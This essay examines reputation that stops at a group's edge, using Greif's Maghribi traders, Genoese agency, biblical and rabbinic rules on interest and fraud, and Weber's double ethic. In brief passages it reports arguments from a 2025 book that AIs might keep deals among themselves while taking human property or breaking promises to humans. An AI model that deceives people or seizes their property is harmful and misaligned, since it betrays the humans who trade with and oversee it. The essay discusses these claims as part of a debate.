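# Group-bounded reputation and double standards toward outsiders in trade

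## Reputation, outsiders and the problem of keeping a deal

A group-bounded reputation depends only on how a trader treats members of the trader's own group. A merchant can earn an excellent reputation among his own people through decades of honest accounts and still cheat strangers whenever it pays. Economic historians, philosophers and experimenters have each studied some part of why honesty stops at the edge of a group and what can extend it to outsiders.

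In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume describes two neighbours who grow corn and bear each other no particular goodwill. One man's crop is ripe today, the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and each needs help with his harvest. Both would gain by working together on one field today and on the other tomorrow. The man whose corn ripens tomorrow would have to help first, and once he had done so, his neighbour would gain nothing by spending a day working in return. He expects this, so he does not help. His neighbour does not help him the next day, and both lose crops that they could have saved.

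Economists call this a commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise when the other party will gain by breaking it after you have performed. Both men know that cooperation would benefit them both, but the deal fails because each reads the other's interests correctly. A promise from the neighbour would not help, since he would make it whether or not he meant to keep it. Thomas Hobbes had made the same point in general terms in a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, writing that where no power stands over both parties, "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after".

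A cash sale avoids the problem of keeping a deal because goods and coin change hands together. In most trade of any size, one party has to rely on the other to keep the deal. A merchant ships cloth before payment arrives, a lender waits months for repayment, or an agent abroad sells a cargo that its owner cannot see. The economic historian Avner Greif built a research programme on this problem. *The fundamental problem of exchange* (Greif 2000) argues that people can trade only if they recognise that a deal would benefit them both and can commit to carrying it out.

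Hobbes's remedy was a common power strong enough to make people keep their agreements. Courts enforce agreements in a modern economy, but a court can favour one side. According to Greif (2006), in *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange*, late medieval Europe had no central legal system that could effectively support trade between merchants from different places, and local elites controlled the local courts, which served local interests. A foreigner who had been cheated might have to bring his case before the cheat's neighbours.

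Reputation sometimes leads traders to keep deals that the law does not enforce. Reputation here means what others expect a trader to do, given what they know of the trader's past conduct. An insider is a member of the trader's own group, which may be a family, a religious minority, a guild or the merchants of one town. An outsider is anyone else who deals with the trader. Insiders usually hear about one another and expect to do business again, so a trader with a bad name among them stands to lose business. It is much less clear whether a good name among insiders gives an outsider any reason to trust the trader.

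People now ask this about AI systems as well, partly because Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued in the *Virginia Law Review* that contract and property rights for AIs would let them and humans trade repeatedly and peacefully. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book on AI risk, maintains that AIs could respect one another's property while taking that of humans. Guive argues instead, in *The case for AI property rights*, that taking human property would make every AI fear for its own.

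### Punishment by one partner, punishment by many

Punishment is bilateral when only the victim stops dealing with a trader who cheats. Under multilateral punishment, people whom the trader did not cheat also refuse to deal with them. The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean. The difference matters most for a trader who has many partners and meets each of them rarely.

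Suppose that an honest deal earns a trader 1 and a dishonest one earns her 3, and that she makes one deal with an insider each period. A gain next period is worth 0.8 of the same gain now, either because she is impatient or because there is a one-in-five chance that her trade will have ended by then. If she stays in good standing, her future insider trade is worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4. Cheating an insider gains her an extra 2 today. If all the insiders would hear of it and refuse to deal with her from then on, she would give up 4 to gain 2, so she deals honestly.

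If news does not spread, only the victim stops trading with her. When she has ten insider partners who each account for a tenth of her trade, she then loses 0.4, far less than the 2 she gains by cheating, so she cheats. At least five of the ten would have to stop trading with her before cheating stopped being worthwhile.

People who seldom meet can still trade honestly, provided that news of how traders behave spreads. Spreading it takes effort, because someone has to establish what happened, someone has to pass it on, and a merchant about to make a deal has to find it worthwhile to ask.

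### What an outsider can count on

Suppose the same trader meets an outsider whom she will never meet again. He has no future business to withdraw, so bilateral punishment cannot deter her, and cheating him earns her the extra 2. Whether she gains overall then depends on how the insiders respond. The carry-over is the share of her future insider business that she loses when people see her cheat an outsider.

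With a carry-over of zero, honesty is worth 1 + 4 = 5 to her and cheating is worth 3 + 4 = 7. If cheating would lose her a quarter of her insider business, it is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and is still the better choice. The two are equal when the carry-over is 2/4, or one half. Below that, she is honest with every insider and cheats the outsider, which is consistent because the same calculation leads to both.

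The one half has no special standing; it comes from the numbers. If honesty earns *h*, cheating earns *d*, and the next period counts for δ of this one, the carry-over has to be at least (*d* − *h*)(1 − δ)/(δ*h*). Here is how the threshold moves when an honest deal still earns 1:

| Worth of the next period | Extra gain from cheating | Value of future insider trade | Carry-over needed to protect the outsider |
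|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2.33 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.5 | none is enough |

On the last line the trader cheats insiders too, because she gains more by cheating than she would lose through total exclusion. On the first, insider trade is so valuable that a fairly small risk to it deters her from cheating the stranger. A flourishing group is therefore good for outsiders in one respect, because its members have more to lose at home. But this helps only if cheating an outsider puts some of that business at risk. If the carry-over is zero, she loses no insider trade by cheating a stranger, even when that trade is worth 9.

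An outsider who may come back has some leverage. Suppose he deals with a group member who also trades with insiders, the chance of his returning is the same after every deal, and once he fails to return he never comes back. The threat of losing his custom is enough by itself to keep her honest only if that chance is at least five in six. With a carry-over of one quarter, a chance of five in eight is enough. The passing stranger is therefore the hard case, and the rest of the argument is mostly about him.

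Carry-over requires that insiders learn of the act, count it as cheating, and change their own dealings because of it. Suppose each insider accounts for an equal share of her trade, the news reaches eight in ten of them, eight in ten of those who hear it call it cheating, and eight in ten of those who call it cheating stop dealing with her. The carry-over is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, just above the threshold. With seven in ten at each step, it falls to 0.343 and she cheats. A stranger can therefore have no protection even in a group where most people hear of the act, most who hear of it disapprove, and most who disapprove act on it.

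News of cheating usually has to come from the victim, who may not know about it. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* gives the example of a used-car salesman who is honest in front of mechanics, who can tell whether a car works, and dishonest with anyone who looks gullible. An outsider who does find out may still be able to complain only to people who would never have traded with the cheat. Greif makes this part of his definition of impersonal exchange, in which a merchant's decision to trade does not depend on expecting to meet the same partner again, on knowing the partner's past conduct, or on being able to report misconduct to the partner's future customers.

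Insiders may also hear the whole story and see nothing wrong in it. They may think that the stranger should have looked after himself, or that the rule against cheating never covered strangers. They may also believe their fellow insider's account over the stranger's.

Insiders' disapproval need not hurt a trader's business. An insider can think her treatment of an outsider disgraceful and still buy from her, because he expects her to treat him as she always has. He may also have no other supplier. Even when some insiders leave, she loses only the business she cannot replace, so a trader with many other insiders waiting to buy loses little by offending a few.

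### Honesty that does not depend on the news

So far the trader has been honest because she would lose by cheating. Hobbes thought one thing besides fear of the consequences might hold people to their word: "a glory or pride in appearing not to need to break it". He thought it too rare to rely on, particularly among people pursuing wealth.

In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume asks why a man who has borrowed money should return it. He argues that if the man's only motive were self-interest or concern for his reputation, he would have no reason to be honest once that concern ceased. Public interest does not supply the missing reason, because a lender may want to be repaid in secret. The public then has no stake in the repayment, yet no moralist would say that the debt lapses. Hume thought that for someone brought up in a society with rules of property, regard for honesty is reason enough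 to pay. He denied only that this regard could be the original motive, since it had to grow out of convention and upbringing.

Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, divides Hume's account of promising into two stages. People first keep their promises because they do not want everyone to distrust them. In a larger society, most people will never learn of a breach, so self-interest is no longer a reliable motive and must be replaced by education, the efforts of politicians and sympathy with the public interest. Self-interest is also unreliable in a small society when a trader deals with a passing stranger, because she does not need his trust, even though everyone whose trust she does need may know her well.

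The trader in the example resembles the "sensible knave" whom Hume imagines in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave observes the general rule of honesty but takes advantage of all the exceptions. He has to keep those exceptions quiet, but a trader with a group-bounded reputation may not need to if the insiders know and do not mind.

Hume answered the knave much as he had earlier closed the *Treatise*, by saying that a person's peace of mind depends on strict observance of the social virtues, and that "a mind will never be able to bear its own survey" if it has failed in them. Peter Millican remarks in *Hume's Ethics* (2023) that it is debatable whether this answer is fully satisfactory. It works on people who already have such a conscience. If cheating the stranger would trouble the trader as much as losing 1 would, a carry-over of one quarter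 is enough to keep her honest, and if it would trouble her as much as losing 2, she will be honest even when nobody is watching.

Conscience can also apply only within a group. *If Anyone Builds It* repeats the standard evolutionary account that people came to dislike cheating because a good name was useful among those they would deal with again, and that natural selection could produce a general distaste more easily than a calculation of when reputation was at stake. A distaste with that origin might or might not extend to strangers, and the book also notes that keeping deals with strangers and foreigners is not universal across known cultures. Hume observed that people love their children more than their nephews, their nephews more than cousins, and cousins more than strangers, and that their sense of duty follows the same order. He also held that justice protects a man's property against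 everyone, and he took this as proof that justice could not rest on affection.

The outsider can therefore infer little about a trader's motives from years of honest dealing among insiders. One would expect the same record from a trader who values honesty for its own sake and from one who is protecting an income worth 4.

Both safeguards can fail at once. European powers and their successors broke many treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist. If Anyone Builds It treats this as the last round of a game, in which the betrayers faced no retaliation, were not deterred by whatever damage they expected to their reputation, and may have felt nothing about deceiving strangers. Guive disputes that they gained from it. He argues that when Andrew Jackson's government removed the Cherokees from land that treaties had secured to them, other tribes found it much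 harder to take American offers seriously, and the costly wars with them got worse. Neither account puts a figure on the loss, so it is hard to say whether it outweighed the gains. The loss Guive describes came from other outsiders, who had reason to think they would be next, and not from Americans refusing to deal with one another.

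## How a merchant coalition kept its members honest

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim west (Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt). By the eleventh century they were trading all over the Muslim Mediterranean. Most of what historians know about them comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat (Old Cairo) where people left discarded writings that might contain the name of God. Many ordinary business papers ended up there too. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents that concern known traders, most of them letters between merchants and the agents who handled their goods in other ports.

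Using an agent in Palermo saved a merchant in Fustat the voyage, but the agent could rob him. The agent could report a lower price than the buyer had paid and keep the difference, or disappear with the cargo. He could also neglect his duties. The merchant had no way to watch him, and prices moved so much that he could not easily tell whether a report of a bad sale was honest.

Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the Maghribis solved this commitment problem through a coalition, a group of traders who hire one another as agents, share news of cheating and shun cheats together. The traders shared this news in their letters, and about 15 per cent of the letters' content is about what other traders had done, more than any subject except reports of transactions.

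Traders knew that others were watching them. Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo sold another man's pepper at a low price because he feared arousing suspicion, and later sold his own for more. He then shared the gain with the owner, though no law required it and he was planning to do less business with him. Greif thinks Khallūf was protecting his name among the other traders. Greif's critics, the economists Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, think he wanted to end an unsatisfactory partnership without trouble, which would also explain the payment.

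### The accusation against Abūn ben Sadaqa

Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Maghribi trader in Jerusalem, was rumoured to have embezzled the money of a Maghribi "elder". In a letter to Hayyim, a trader from Palermo with whom he had done business before, Abūn complained that Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters and that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". In another letter he wrote that nobody in those lands would go into partnership with him. He asked Hayyim to greet the Maghribi travellers by name for him, and he added his North African birthplace to his signature. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, interprets the greetings and the signature as attempts to keep his place in the group. The historian Jessica Goldberg found that Abūn cleared himself of the charge but had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates.

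Edwards and Ogilvie read the affair as legal because an English translation of the letter mentions a "court". Greif answers that the original word is *majlis*, which could mean almost any place where people gathered, and that the letter is mostly about Abūn's reputation.

Greif also holds that people with no part in the quarrel punished Abūn. Hayyim is a poor example, because his father was the dead trader whose money was in question, according to a footnote in Greif's own reply. A victim's son might well refuse to deal with the accused even if nobody else cared. Abūn's complaint that no one would work with him is better evidence of collective refusal.

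### The lowest wage that keeps an agent honest

Greif restated his 1993 model in *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*, chapter 9 of his 2006 book *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*. There are more agents than merchants, and each merchant employs one agent at a time. The agent either deals honestly and collects a wage *W*, or cheats and takes *α*. A merchant fires an agent who cheats and keeps one who is honest, though events such as war or bankruptcy end the arrangement anyway with probability *τ* each season. As before, a payoff next season is worth *δ* times the same payoff this season.

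For an agent who stays honest, the job is worth

*V* = *W* + *δ*[(1 − *τ*)*V* + *τH*],

where *H* is what he can expect next season if he is out of work with a clean record. If he cheats, he gets *α* at once and then has only *C*, the prospects of an unemployed cheat. He is therefore honest as long as

*V* ≥ *α* + *δC*.

The lowest honest wage makes the two sides equal. The coalition lowers that wage by making *C* small.

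Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose there are 100 merchants and 110 agents, and one arrangement in ten ends each season for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct. Ninety agents keep their jobs, and the other twenty compete for ten vacancies, so each of them has a 50% chance of being hired. Suppose also that cheating brings in 10, *δ* is 0.9, and an agent out of work earns nothing.

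In a coalition, no member ever again hires an agent who has cheated. Cheating brings the agent 10 and nothing afterwards, so honesty has to be worth only 10 to him, and a wage of 1.08 a season is enough to keep him honest. If only the merchant he robbed refuses to hire him, he has the same even chance of a new job as any other agent looking for work, and the lowest wage that keeps him honest rises to 5.95. A merchant who would gain 4 a season from an agent, before paying him, will hire one at the lower wage but not at the higher.

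The wage goes up when cheating pays more, when agents can live better without work, when arrangements break up more often, or when cheats can get hired more easily. It goes down when agents are more patient or when honest agents find new work quickly. In the example, doubling the gain from cheating doubles the coalition wage to 2.16. Cutting *δ* from 0.9 to 0.8 raises it almost as much, to 2.13.

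### Why a merchant who was not wronged refuses a cheat

A merchant has an obvious reason not to rehire an agent who cheated him. The other merchants have lost nothing, so some might hire the agent if he is capable and nobody else wants him.

Greif argues that a merchant must pay a known cheat more to keep him honest. Because the cheat's reputation is already ruined, no one else will hire him if war or bankruptcy ends his new job, so he gains less from behaving well. In the example, he must be paid 1.90 a season to keep him from taking the goods, while an agent with a clean record needs only 1.08, so the merchant prefers to hire the agent with the clean record.

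In the model, all agents are equally inclined to cheat, so having cheated once does not show that an agent has a worse character. Nobody punishes a merchant who hires a cheater, either. A cheater costs more to hire only because merchants expect one another to refuse him. If they stopped expecting this, he would cost no more than anyone else, and they would have no reason to refuse him.

This result is discouraging for outsiders. Greif's merchants avoid a colleague who has done something for which they expect other merchants to avoid him, and robbing a stranger may or may not be such an offense. They do not infer from the robbery itself that he is a thief they should keep away from.

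In a further version of the model, a merchant can pay a fee each season to join an information network, where he learns what has happened to the other members. Joining is worthwhile if the fee is less than the wages it saves him. The network pools only members' experiences, so when an agent robs a merchant who has not joined, members do not learn of it from the victim. Agents cheat a non-member who offers them only the ordinary coalition wage.

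Most Maghribis were both merchants and agents, which gave the group a second way to punish cheating. If a trader cheated while acting as an agent, others could cheat him as a merchant without penalty, so his own capital served as a bond for his honesty. Around 1041, a Tunisian trader accused of keeping the proceeds of a sale complained that everyone who owed him money "conspired to keep it from" him. In Greif's count, 71 per cent of the Maghribi traders who appear more than once acted in both roles, compared with 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa.

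### What the coalition does for an outsider

*Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie 2008) quotes Greif's 1989 definition of the coalition at length. The coalition's merchants agree "never to employ an agent who cheated while operating for a coalition member". This rule protects only members. Under the same definition, agents may cheat a merchant who has himself been caught cheating, so an expelled member is unprotected too.

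The 2006 chapter covers what happens when two such groups begin to meet in the same ports. Everyone can tell who belongs to which group, and a merchant may now hire an agent from the other one. If that agent robs him, the agent's own people might treat it as cheating or ignore it. Greif points out that their earlier habits don't determine which, because the situation had never arisen. He therefore has the merchant assign a probability to their treating it as cheating, and this probability represents the carry-over.

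The table continues the example. A lasting arrangement is one that survives each season with the same nine-in-ten chance as before.

| Who hires the agent | What the agent's own group does if he cheats | Lowest honest wage |
|---|---|---|
| A fellow member | Shuns him | 1.08 |
| An outsider, in a lasting arrangement | Shuns him with probability one half | 1.86 |
| An outsider, in a lasting arrangement | Ignores it | 2.64 |
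| An outsider, for a single voyage | Shuns him | 1.82 |
| An outsider, for a single voyage | Ignores it | 10.00 |

An outsider who can offer steady work gets honest service for 2.64 a season, even if the agent's group ignores what happens to outsiders, because the agent does not want to lose a job that pays more than twice what he could get at home. The agent's reputation among his own people contributes nothing to this honesty. An outsider who needs an agent only once would have to pay the full 10 that the agent could steal, so he would lose as much by paying for honesty as by being robbed.

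If the group shuns agents who rob outsiders, a single voyage costs 1.82, which many merchants could afford. A passing stranger therefore gains far more from this shunning than a regular customer does.

### Why groups stay apart when mixed trade would pay

Suppose both groups are coalitions. A merchant can hire a fellow member for 1.08 and send him abroad, or hire a local, who knows the market and does not have to move. If the merchant thinks there is an even chance that the local's group would punish a theft from an outsider, the local costs 1.86. The local is then worth hiring only if he earns the merchant at least 0.78 a season more than the fellow member would. If the local's group would certainly ignore the theft, he has to earn at least 1.55 more. If his advantage is smaller than that, the merchant does not hire him, even though both men would have gained from the arrangement.

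Greif proves that when an agent from another coalition offers no extra advantage, merchants will hire him only if they are sure that his coalition would punish him for cheating an outsider and would not penalise him for serving one honestly. The slightest doubt about either is enough to stop two coalitions from hiring each other's agents, even if no one dislikes foreigners or has agreed to exclude them.

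The Maghribis expanded by emigrating from North Africa to other trading centres, where they went on hiring one another for generations. They thought trade with the Christian world was the most profitable, yet they did not use the Jewish merchants of Italy as agents. Greif takes this as evidence that religion was not what kept the group separate. A coalition that rarely does business with outsiders has few chances to cheat them, so it is hard to judge from its past dealings how it treats them.

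The result changes when only one of the groups is a coalition. A merchant from a place without collective punishment pays an agent 5.95 at home but can hire a coalition agent for 2.64, even if the coalition would not punish the agent for stealing from him. The coalition agent accepts less because his alternatives among his own people are poor. If the coalition treated honest service to a foreigner as cheating, he would cost 3.45. Greif argues that such penalties can keep groups apart if agents care enough about the future, but in this example the foreign merchant would still hire him. Coalition merchants have no such reason to hire abroad, because foreign agents cost more than their own. Greif connects this asymmetry with the fact that merchants from Latin Europe moved into the Muslim world's trade while few went in the other direction.

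### The Genoese did it differently

Genoese merchants worked the same sea as the Maghribis about a century later, with similar ships and goods. They also needed agents, and in the notarial records of 1154 to 1164, family members carried only about 6 per cent of the money sent abroad through agents. But the Genoese did not gossip about agents. When the Vivaldi brothers set out in 1291 to sail straight from Genoa to the Far East, their contracts gave the destination as Majorca, "even for the Byzantine Empire". A study of a sixteenth-century Genoese family archive found thousands of letters, none of which disclosed the details of a deal to anyone outside it.

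On Greif's account, Genoa had settled on bilateral punishment. The two arrangements were equally rational, since each makes sense for a merchant who expects everyone else to follow it. He thinks each society's past made one of them the focal point, the rule people expected one another to follow. The Maghribis had adopted from their Muslim surroundings the idea that every member of the community must help to right a wrong, and Jewish teaching also made all the people of Israel responsible for one another. They had also kept up their ties as an immigrant group, which gave them a way to pass news. Genoa was full of newcomers, and its religious and feudal culture put more emphasis on individual obligations.

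Bilateral punishment was not enough to make the Genoese honest with one another. In the simple model, an agent who cheats goes back to looking for work, but in Genoa he could use the stolen capital to set up as a merchant and hire agents on the same terms as his victim. Greif calculates that to make honesty more attractive, merchants would have had to pay their agents the whole profit and part of the capital. The Genoese therefore needed courts, and they built up a large legal system to record and enforce contracts.

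Merchants who relied on bilateral punishment also had more reason to make jobs last. In the example, if one arrangement in five broke up each season instead of one in ten, and the chance of finding new work stayed the same, the honest wage would rise by 0.45 under bilateral punishment but by only 0.08 in the coalition. Greif uses this difference to explain why the Genoese, unlike the Maghribis, developed family firms that outlived any one merchant.

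In Genoa, a cheat's reputation protected hardly anyone beyond his current employer, so it gave insiders little protection that outsiders lacked. A foreign agent cost a Genoese merchant no more than a local one, and from 1155 to 1164 at least 18 per cent of the funds that Genoese sent abroad through agents went to or with non-Genoese. But how much a cheated foreigner could recover depended on the courts, which local people controlled, and on whether his own town could make Genoa answer for the debt under community responsibility.

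### Edwards and Ogilvie's objections

Edwards and Ogilvie deny that the Maghribis were so different from other merchants. They point out that the traders used both Jewish and Muslim courts, sometimes for the same transaction. They cite Gil for cases in which the Muslim authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They add that the "informal cooperation" of business friends often went together with a formal partnership that set investments, shares and dates for rendering accounts.

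Greif replies that he never said the Maghribis stayed out of court. He asks whether courts could stop an agent abroad from cheating. In all the sources his critics cite, he finds at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents, and no Muslim court is known to have heard any of them. In one, from 1085, a merchant pursued a former partner who had been avoiding him for about ten years. Roughly three-quarters of agency arrangements were "formal friendships", in which traders served each other without pay and had very little legal protection, which suggests that they were not relying on courts.

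In their published article, Edwards and Ogilvie also suggest that the lawsuits may not have survived, because Muslim courts wrote in Arabic script and the Geniza was meant for papers in Hebrew letters. Greif answers that the Geniza contains many Arabic documents, and that they show Maghribis in court over estates and other matters. This seems a good answer, but counting lawsuits cannot settle the question because, as Greif himself notes, a court that deters cheating would also leave few of them. In the case of the Tunisian trader, legal and reputational pressure worked together. His accuser appealed to the court several times and threatened, if that failed, to denounce him to Jewish communities "in east and west".

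The critics also point out that Maghribis did business with non-Maghribis. Greif went through their examples and counted six Muslim agents and partners, or at most ten, against at least 550 Maghribi ones. He adds that his theory predicts a few such cases. An outside agent has less to lose by cheating, because he cannot expect other members to hire him later. He therefore costs more to hire, but a merchant will still use him if he brings in enough. Greif compares these figures with the Genoese 18 per cent and calls the gap too large to dismiss. The comparison is rougher than he implies, because the Genoese figure is a share of money and covers all non-Genoese, while the Maghribi one is a share of people and covers only Muslims. Greif describes agents from the Jewish communities of Europe, Byzantium and Spain as uncommon but gives no count.

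Edwards and Ogilvie's broadest claim is that no closed coalition existed. The published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* accepts that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements, but it finds no coalition in any of Greif's examples. Greif says that he had been describing such a web all along and never claimed the group was exclusive. This is hard to reconcile with his 1989 definition, in which each member "will employ only member agents". In 2012 he defends the more modest position that Maghribis mostly hired Maghribis because it was cheaper, and he accepts that historians may still disagree about where the group ended.

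### What rests on the disputed history

The reasoning about wages does not depend on the Geniza documents. A merchant who expects others to refuse to hire a cheat has reason to refuse too, and a group's agents are more expensive for outsiders to hire when outsiders are unsure how the group treats members who rob them. Edwards and Ogilvie could accept this reasoning, but they dispute whether it describes the Maghribis.

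If courts did much of the enforcement, the Maghribis' honesty toward one another is weaker evidence for what reputation can do alone, and outsiders who could go to the same Muslim courts may also have had some protection. Greif's cultural explanation is even more vulnerable, because it is meant to explain why the Maghribis and the Genoese enforced their agreements differently, and so depends on their having done so.

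The debate between Greif and his critics settles very little about dealings with outsiders. The five accusations and disputes they argue over most closely all concern dealings among the traders themselves. Greif does mention a Maghribi who fell out with a Christian partner, accused the partner of bringing a false witness against him, and fled to avoid the trial. But he mentions the case only to show that it was not a dispute between Maghribis, and he does not report whether other Maghribis kept doing business with the man who fled.

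## Moral codes with one rule for members and another for strangers

An outsider who hires a coalition's agent has to guess whether the agent's own people would consider it cheating to rob the outsider. A written moral code can remove some of the guesswork by stating in advance what members owe outsiders. The most famous code with two rules is about loans. Deuteronomy 23:19-20 forbids an Israelite to lend money or food to his brother at interest, but adds: "To a foreigner you may lend upon interest".

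Bratcher and Hatton (2000), in *Translation commentary on Deuteronomy 23:19*, explain that "brother" here means any fellow Israelite, and that the Hebrew word for interest literally means "bite". They also note that Israelites had to release one another from debts in the seventh year but did not have to do the same for a foreigner.

Readers have long disagreed about who counted as a foreigner. The online commentary KJV Study distinguishes the Hebrew word used here, *nokri*, from *ger*, a foreigner who had settled among the Israelites. An older commentary in Bible Study Tools' *Deuteronomy 23:20* reports that some Jewish writers confined the permission to charge interest to the seven nations of Canaan and exempted Edomites and Ishmaelites as kin. The commentary itself applies the permission mainly to trading peoples such as the Phoenicians, who made a profit with the money and could reasonably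 share it. On this reading, the rule has less to do with who belongs than with what the loan is for, and nationality is a rough way to tell a poor neighbour borrowing to eat from a merchant borrowing to trade.

### Charging a stranger and cheating one

The rule is a double standard, since it permits interest on loans to outsiders and forbids it on loans to insiders, but it does not permit fraud. Suppose an Israelite lends 100 to a neighbour without interest and 100 to a Phoenician merchant at ten per cent. The neighbour owes 100 and the merchant owes 110, and both knew and agreed to these terms. The lender has denied the merchant a favour that he does his neighbour, but he has not wronged him. He would cheat the merchant only if he did something further, such as recording the debt as 120.

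Jewish law deals with fraud against outsiders separately, and one of its main texts on the subject is Leviticus 25. The chapter describes a poor Israelite who sells himself as a servant to a foreigner living in the land. His family may buy him back at a price based on the number of years left until the jubilee, when he would go free anyway. They could save money by undercounting those years, but verse 50 requires them to calculate the price with the buyer.

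Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, drew a general rule from this verse. In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Theft 7:12*, he forbids a Jew to mislead a gentile in an account even when the gentile is under his power, and all the more when he is not. Anyone who gives short measure, to a Jew or a gentile, breaks a commandment and must make up the difference. Maimonides starts with the case in which the trader's self-interest protects the foreigner least, because a foreigner under the trader's power can't retaliate and may have nowhere else to go, much like the passing stranger whom a trader could cheat without consequence.

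Later books repeat and tighten the rule. The *Sefer HaChinukh*, a medieval work on the commandments excerpted in hebrewbible.app's *Leviticus 25:50 Halakhah*, applies it everywhere and at all times. *The Rules [Governing] Measures, Weights, and Charging Excessive Prices*, from the Alter Rebbe's code, extends it to even a negligibly short measure. Maimonides also requires a seller to disclose any defect he knows of. According to My Jewish Learning's *Misrepresentation and Fraud in Jewish Law* (2000), the ban on deceiving buyers applies even when the buyer loses no money.

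Some rules did treat gentiles differently. *Bava Kamma 113*, a summary of one page of the Talmud by the study site Hadran, includes a ruling that a Jew must return a gentile's lost property if keeping it would profane God's name, and another that he need not correct a mistake in paying a gentile. The ruling on lost property resembles the one on interest, since it concerns a service that members owe one another. The ruling on mistakes comes closer to allowing cheating, because someone who keeps quiet about an error gains at the other person's expense, though he has not caused the error, which is what Maimonides forbids.

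### The good name of the whole community

Another reason for honesty is to avoid profaning God's name, in Hebrew *chilul Hashem*. Rabbenu Bahya, a medieval commentator excerpted in Hadran's (2024) collection of sources, holds that robbing a gentile is a greater sin than robbing an Israelite because it brings the Torah into disrepute. He limits an older, more permissive reading to the years when the Israelites were conquering Canaan.

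Besides the religious reason, a community can have a commercial reason to stop its members from cheating strangers. In a hypothetical community of 200 traders, each fraud that comes to light makes outsiders a little warier of them all, and every trader loses 0.05 in future business. A trader who gains an extra 2 by cheating a stranger then costs the community 10 if the fraud is discovered, of which she bears only 0.05. She still gains by cheating, but her neighbours have a reason to stop her, and if they shun her for it, the carry-over is no longer zero. The loss is larger still where outsiders hold the whole community liable for her debt. However, the neighbours could also protect themselves by concealing the fraud, since they lose business only if outsiders learn of it.

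The Talmud discusses a version of the question whether a person may cheat an outsider if nobody would find out. Two rabbis of the Roman period, Ishmael and Akiva, disagreed about a lawsuit between an Israelite and a heathen. Ishmael would have let the judge apply whichever side's law favoured the Israelite, and use a subterfuge if neither did. Akiva rejected the subterfuge for the sake of God's name. The Talmud then considers whether Akiva would have allowed it if God's name were not at stake, and raises the objection that he elsewhere taught that robbing a heathen is forbidden in itself. It derives that teaching from the same passage of Leviticus about the servant's price. The rabbis had noticed, as Hume later did, that concern for reputation gives no reason to be honest when nobody would find out, whereas a rule against the theft itself still applies.

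Jewish sources also give peace between neighbours as a reason for treating gentiles well. According to texts that Sefaria collects on "the ways of peace", charity collectors in a mixed town should support the gentile poor along with the Jewish poor, and Jews should bury the gentile dead and comfort their mourners. These duties go beyond honest dealing and give outsiders some of the favours that members do for each other.

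Christian scripture goes furthest on lending. In Luke 6:34-35, which Worthy.Bible's *Deuteronomy Chapter 23 Verse 19* prints alongside the older rule, Jesus says that even sinners lend to sinners, and tells his followers to lend to their enemies without expecting anything back. The first letter of Peter also appeals to the community's good name, urging Christians to behave well among the gentiles so that people who speak ill of them will see their good deeds.

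The *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century manual of Islamic law by al-Marghinani of the Hanafi school, clearly distinguishes interest from fraud. A Muslim merchant who enters enemy country under a safe-conduct may not seize its people's property, because by asking for the safe-conduct he promised to leave them alone, and breaking that promise would be treachery. Yet Abu Hanifa, the school's founder, thought that the same merchant could take interest from them there, though he could not take it from a Muslim at home. His pupil Abu Yusuf disagreed, as did al-Shafi'i, the founder of another school, but the jurists who allowed the interest still forbade treachery.

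People don't always follow these rules. An outsider can learn from a code what a member's own community would call wrong, but not how often members do it or whether anyone will act on his complaint.

### Weber's two ethics

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that a code with two rules was left over from a time when such codes existed everywhere. His *General Economic History* (1923), compiled from his students' notes after his death, describes two attitudes to gain that originally existed side by side. Within the clan or household, piety and custom kept people from pursuing profit at one another's expense. Outside it, the pursuit of gain had no limits, because every foreigner was "originally an enemy in relation to whom no ethical restrictions apply".

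In Weber's chapter on the origins of commerce, which appears in Oregon State University's *The Development of Commerce*, the oldest trade takes place only between tribes, and insiders hardly trade with each other at all. His internal ethic restricts even honest profit, so it differs from a code under which merchants are honest at home and crooked abroad. The Maghribis no longer lived under such an ethic, since they made their living by trading with and through one another.

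According to Weber, modern capitalism required people to change how they dealt with both family and strangers. They began to keep accounts within the family, which ended the old piety there, and to accept limits on how they made money from strangers. Project Syndicate's *The Irreligious Market Ethic* calls the earlier arrangement a "double-ethic" and describes a shift from trust between particular people to economic norms that apply to everyone.

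Weber's starting point, a world where no restrictions applied to dealings with foreigners, is very sweeping. It is hard to reconcile with Leviticus 25, an ancient code that requires honest accounts with a foreigner. *Max Weber on the Market's Impersonality and Ethic*, a paper from the Mercatus Center's Hayek Program, criticizes the later part of his account. It argues that Weber did not apply his picture of the market as impersonal consistently, and that his descriptions of actual trade imply a different picture. If real markets were never so impersonal, the contrast between warm dealings inside the group and cold ones outside it is less sharp than he made it.

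Weber's treatment of Jewish commerce is the part of his account that has held up worst. He rejected his contemporary Werner Sombart's claim that Jews had created the spirit of capitalism. But he also wrote that Judaism had "maintained the originally universal dualism", and that this led to tax farming and the financing of rulers, a kind of business he called "pariah capitalism". His only evidence for the dualism in that passage is the permission to take interest from foreigners. Yet Jewish ethics also had strict rules for dealing with outsiders, as Maimonides's rulings on measures and accounts show.

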